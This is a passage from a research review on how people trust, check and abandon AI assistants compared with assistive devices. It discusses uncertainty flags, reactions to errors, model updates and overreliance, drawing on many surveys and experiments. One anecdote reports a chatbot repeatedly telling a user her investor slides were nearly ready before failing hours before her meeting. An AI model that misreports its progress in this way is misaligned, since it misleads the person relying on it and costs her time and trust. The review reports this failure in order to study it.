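The puzzle experiment suggests how far real signals fall short of the example of 100 answers. Poelitz and colleagues calculated what would happen if each model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its own median. Depending on the model, it would hedge on 57% to 68% of its wrong moves but also on 41% to 48% of its right ones.

If an app gave 20 wrong answers in 100 and flagged answers at about the middle of those rates, it would flag about 12 wrong answers and 36 right ones. A quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 15% of the others. The flags would then change a sensible user's behaviour only if the effort of a check were between 15% and 25% of the harm of an error. For an error that wastes ten minutes, the check would have to take between one and a half and two and a half minutes. The blind user who needs three minutes to take more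 photos should therefore ignore these flags, although the more accurate flags in the first example would have saved that person an hour.

Flagging fewer answers helps only if the app keeps the flags that are most often right. False alarms also do harm beyond the time users spend checking them. In the betting game, five correct answers given with low confidence were enough to lower people's later bets. A user who checks 48 flagged answers and finds nothing wrong with 36 of them may well start ignoring the flags before the next real error.

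A flag that identifies the possible error can also make checking quicker. A blind person who hears "The last digit of the date is unclear" knows what to photograph again or what to ask a sighted friend, but after "I may be wrong" they have to start from the beginning. In the U-Lens experiment, people averaged 2.7 minutes per check when the system explained the possible error and 3.5 minutes when they had only the sentence labels.

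An app that cannot estimate its own errors well may do better to give details that users can compare with what they already know. In the puzzle experiment, precise descriptions made people less likely to accept wrong moves, even without any estimate of uncertainty. The woman with the bag of salad caught the app's mistake because it gave her a month and a year. If it had told her only that the salad was out of date, she might have thrown it away.

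## General assistants in everyday use, and which device findings carry over

Most users of a general assistant such as ChatGPT can see the screen and could use a search engine instead. They still run into errors, but people who use assistants every day mostly keep using them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, two-hour interviews and visits to homes and offices. Google funded the study, which took place in 2025.

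One business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the slides were nearly ready, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make them herself. She did not consider giving up the chatbot, because she credited it with much larger benefits, including help in leaving a religious cult. A medical student found a made-up figure in a chatbot's investment advice. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Like the wheelchair user who gets into an unreliable chair every morning, he relied on something he didn't trust, but unlike the wheelchair user, he could get help elsewhere.

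Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weigh errors against what the AI lets them do, and that older theories of trust in machines no longer explain this behaviour well. The interviews support the first claim better than the second. Lee and See had already separated trust from reliance, and many veterans kept wearing prosthetic arms that sometimes moved on their own. The researchers also recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had quit after a serious error.

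### What users do after an error

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from tools like ChatGPT. About half (49%) said such answers had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Two people reported cutting back, and some others had returned to ordinary web search. These reports came from open-ended answers, so more people may have cut back without mentioning it. Some lost trust only when the survey showed them a false answer.

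Some participants adjusted their trust to the task. One trusted an answer completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. This is consistent with what Lee and See recommend, but people can adjust only to errors they know about. In this survey, 14% were unsure whether they had ever received a false answer. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

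*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates rather than their memories, covering 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. Students tended to use ChatGPT more in the week after it had apologised often, and less in the week after they had often reworded requests or shown frustration. A busy period of coursework could explain part of this. The apologies also tended to come with a correction, so the result does not show that an apology alone increases use. One student debugging assembly code got an apology at every turn but never a working fix. Exchanges like this stalled, and the students did not return to them.

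In the same article's model of how long students kept using ChatGPT, those who had received more wrong or inconsistent answers kept using it much longer. That result is not credible, because the model has 23 predictors for only 36 students. It also treats the last message in each donated history as the moment the student quit, although some students presumably used ChatGPT again after that.

In the much larger set of conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, the share of answers that users questioned varied widely. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 70% of checkable answers, compared with 28.7% overall. The wording of an answer made less difference. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of objections to acceptances was 4% higher.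 After partial refusals, the ratio of objections to acceptances was about twice as high as usual. In conversations about technical problems, answers that expressed uncertainty were followed by slightly more requests for support but fewer objections, so expressing uncertainty may sometimes lead users to ask for support instead of objecting.

31.9% of answers referred to research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% gave a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected these references was wrong about a third of the time in a small check, and saved conversations can lose their links. Still, a user who wants to check a claim that "research shows" something often has to find the research first, which takes longer with a screen reader.

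### Who stops using chatbots, and why

Surveys of people who don't use chatbots rarely separate those who quit from those who never started. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 51% of whom said they never use chatbots. Among these non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave privacy and 45% gave doubts about accuracy. Doubts about accuracy were a major or minor reason for 76% of non-users, or about 39% of all US adults. Some of them may have tried a chatbot and given up, but the published figures do not show how many.

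The way researchers ask also affects the reasons people give. In *Taking no seriously*, a survey by the AI company Inflection AI, 101 non-users first explained in their own words why they didn't use chatbots, and by far the most common answer was that they had no use for one. They then saw a list of 25 possible reasons and agreed with many of them. Pew also gave its respondents a list, so its 45% is probably higher than the share who would have mentioned accuracy unprompted. The survey of hearing-aid owners in Chile had the opposite problem, because its list left out faulty aids.

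People who quit may have reasons unrelated to errors. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by more than 295% in March 2026, after OpenAI's deal with the US government. Some former users urged others to switch to Claude, a rival chatbot, and some who had cancelled said they might return. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports a 31% fall in heavy daily use over a year, but Pew's survey, which represents all US adults, suggests that use is rising.

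Errors probably play some part in why people stop using AI assistants. In *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026), teachers who worried about false answers, privacy or opaque algorithms were more anxious about AI, and anxious teachers were more inclined to stop using it. But the survey measured only intentions, which may not match what the teachers did. Quitting is also easy to miss. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) notes that students who practise English with AI in their free time can stop without telling anybody. Data on people who have given up voice assistants or AI agents are even scarcer.

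### Testing the device findings

A finding about devices should carry over if the condition that produces it also exists for general assistants.

| Finding about devices | Condition behind it | Does it hold for general assistants? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is one cause of abandonment among several | People also stop because of discomfort, little benefit or changed needs | Yes. People also stay away or leave because of privacy, politics or having no use for a chatbot | Carries over |
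| People more readily drop what they got easily | A long wait gives people time to judge whether they need the device | Almost everybody can get a chatbot in minutes, so there is no slower group to compare | Unknown |
| People without a substitute keep using what they distrust | Doing without is worse than an occasional failure | For some disabled people, yes. Most other users have search engines and rival chatbots | Partly |
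| Early failure teaches people to return to an old method | The old method works, and the user stops practising with the new one | The old method exists, but studies of regular users miss beginners who gave up | Unknown |
| People who had a say in choosing a device tend to keep it | Somebody else often makes the choice | Only where an employer picks the tool or a company replaces the model | Partly |
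| Support after delivery can raise confidence, with little proof that it increases use | A professional can find a problem that the user has not reported | No professional follows up | No |
| A real fix restores more trust than words do | The user can tell that the device now works | For computer code that runs, yes. For many factual answers, no | Partly |

The link Phillips and Zhao found between easy procurement and abandonment would be hard to test with chatbots. Researchers could compare paying subscribers with people who use free versions, but subscribers probably wanted more from the chatbot before they paid for it. Giving up a chatbot is also less significant than giving up a wheelchair, because the person can return to it the same day.

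Most users can easily switch to another chatbot. Respondents to Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* had used 4.2 chatbots on average. One salesman in the study by Beacock and colleagues switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck, and DeepSeek solved his problem at once. A blind person can also replace one chatbot with another, but a second chatbot can't replace a sighted friend, because both chatbots may misread the same label.

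Beacock and colleagues found that people with unpredictable lives and little outside support used AI for the widest range of problems. One woman, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends, called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister". Like the wheelchair users, she had few alternatives, but she talked about what she had gained rather than about distrust.

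An early failure could do more harm with a general assistant than with a single-purpose device. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people tended to think an AI model either can or cannot do something. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people also carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone whose first request fails might therefore dismiss other uses that would have worked. An early success can mislead in the same way, as when a user trusts a chatbot's travel plans because it writes fluent letters.

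The lack of follow-up matters most for people who don't know that anything is wrong. In the FAMOUS trial, clinics telephone new hearing-aid users after seven days, but nobody calls new chatbot users to ask about errors. There may be some demand for lessons. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, found that 151 of 373 non-users had not heard of chatbots or could not use them, and that 70.2% of that group wanted help understanding and using them. The "no" in the table could change if rehabilitation services taught people to use AI tools and then followed up, as some clinics do with hearing aids.

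### Errors that users never learn about

A wheelchair user knows when a wheel comes off. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people get no such evidence that an AI assistant has failed, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much this record affected whether people followed the assistant's advice.

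When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they did not learn the answers, they followed the first assistant 38% of the time and the second 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive when participants did not learn the answers.

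If people cannot tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, they will not notice when a company fixes a fault either. The Swedish men with implanted electrodes could see that their new hands opened by mistake less often, but a blind person whose app has begun to read dates correctly cannot tell unless somebody checks. The finding that a real fix restores trust more than words do therefore depends on users being able to notice the improvement.

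The experiments probably exaggerate the problem for everyday questions. The researchers chose questions that people found hard, and in a trial run participants got only 47% right, about what guessing would give. They also had the assistant argue for its wrong answers. By contrast, the woman with the bag of salad knew enough to reject a bad answer without feedback.

### Trust in a model that has changed

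A hearing-aid owner who has learned where the aid works poorly can use that knowledge for years. Chatbot users have less time to use what they learn, because companies keep changing the models. Suppose a chatbot has answered 45 of someone's 50 questions correctly, and the company then replaces its model with one that is right 70% of the time on the same kind of question. After 20 more answers, 14 of them right, a user who counts all 70 together will expect the chatbot to be right 84% of the time (59/70), and so will still trust it too much despite having noticed every error. A user who counts only the 20 new answers will expect 70%.

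People seem slow to adjust their trust when a system changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. The same inertia could keep someone who gave up on an early model from trying a much better one.

Updating an AI system can make its users perform worse even when the new version is more accurate. In the experiments for *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people worked with an AI system for 150 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. People did better than those who kept the old version if the new one introduced no new mistakes, but worse if it made mistakes in new places, because they had to relearn when to overrule it.

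Suppose an app misreads only curved labels, which make up 20 of every 100, and its user always asks a friend about those, so the user accepts no wrong answers. An update then fixes the curved labels but makes the app misread 15 shiny ones. The app is now more accurate, but the user still asks the friend about 20 labels the app would have read correctly and accepts 15 wrong answers. The user needs to know which labels the app now misreads, and a notice that it has improved would not help.

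Some users also object to losing a version they know. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the protest hashtag Keep4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28% complained that nothing else was equivalent. The account owners had chosen to protest, so their posts don't show what most users thought. But these people did not see a newer model as a substitute, even though one was easily available. They also had no say in the change, and device users most often give up when that happens. Wu's data do not show how many of the protesters left ChatGPT.

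In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive topic, whichever model the user had selected. Users will find it hard to learn where a model fails if they don't know when they are using it.

Frequent changes also make abandonment harder to measure. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) followed millions of first uses of AI models for twelve weeks and counted users as staying only if they kept using the same model, so someone who moved to its successor would count as having left. Experienced users stayed longer than others, but such data cannot show whether they trusted the model more.

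### The risk of relying too much

Comparing general assistants with assistive devices may focus on the wrong problem. Rehabilitation researchers worry mainly about disuse, when people reject a device that could help them, but with general assistants the larger danger seems to be misuse, when people rely on a system too much. The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the US and Britain for *AI chatbots* (2026) and found that 35.5% of users rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A chatbot company that aimed for continued use, as many hearing-aid trials do, could make this overreliance worse.

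The objection is right that continued use is a poor measure of success for a system that people often cannot check. But even in the general population, people do not always rely too much on such systems. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants who had seen a tool make a single error bid much less for it than it was worth.

Disabled users risk both trusting AI too much and trusting it too little. Nearly half of the blind or low-vision people surveyed by Garg and colleagues would usually let AI read a medication label, while two participants in the Be My AI study refused to. The same person could accept a wrong dose because the answer sounded certain, then refuse to ask about a letter that the app would have read correctly. Either mistake can harm a blind person more than a sighted one, because errors are harder to notice and the alternative to using AI may be to wait for help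 or give up some privacy. This evidence comes from separate studies of different people, so nobody knows how often the same person makes both mistakes.

The theoretical model in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the two risks go together. It defines trust as checking less often. A user gains b from each use of a safe system and loses ε with each check, so checking every time yields b − ε, never checking yields b and never using the system yields nothing. If ε is larger than b, checking every time is worse than not using the system, and the user has to check rarely, accept everything or give up the system. The last two are the extremes of misuse and disuse, and people who find checking burdensome have the most reason to choose them. Similarly, in the example of the 100 flagged answers, the person who had to wait six minutes for a volunteer did best to check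 nothing.

Bashir and colleagues find that safe systems become widely used only if penalties for unsafe ones exceed the extra cost of making a system safe and checking is easy enough for users to do occasionally. They have no data on real users, and they assume that checking is equally easy for everybody. If it is harder for blind people, sighted users might catch a company's errors on clear photos while nobody notices its errors on the blurred or tilted photos that blind people often take.

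Making answers easier to check would reduce both risks. An app that told blind users how to turn a tin so that the date was readable would help those who trust every answer as well as those who trust none. An apology or a general warning would shift trust in the same direction for both groups, even though one should trust the app more and the other less.

Not every device finding is relevant to every user. A sighted student who stops using a chatbot after an error may only spend a few more minutes on a search engine, and only the company has much reason to win that student back. Giving up a tool does more harm when the alternative is slow, expensive or takes up someone else's time.
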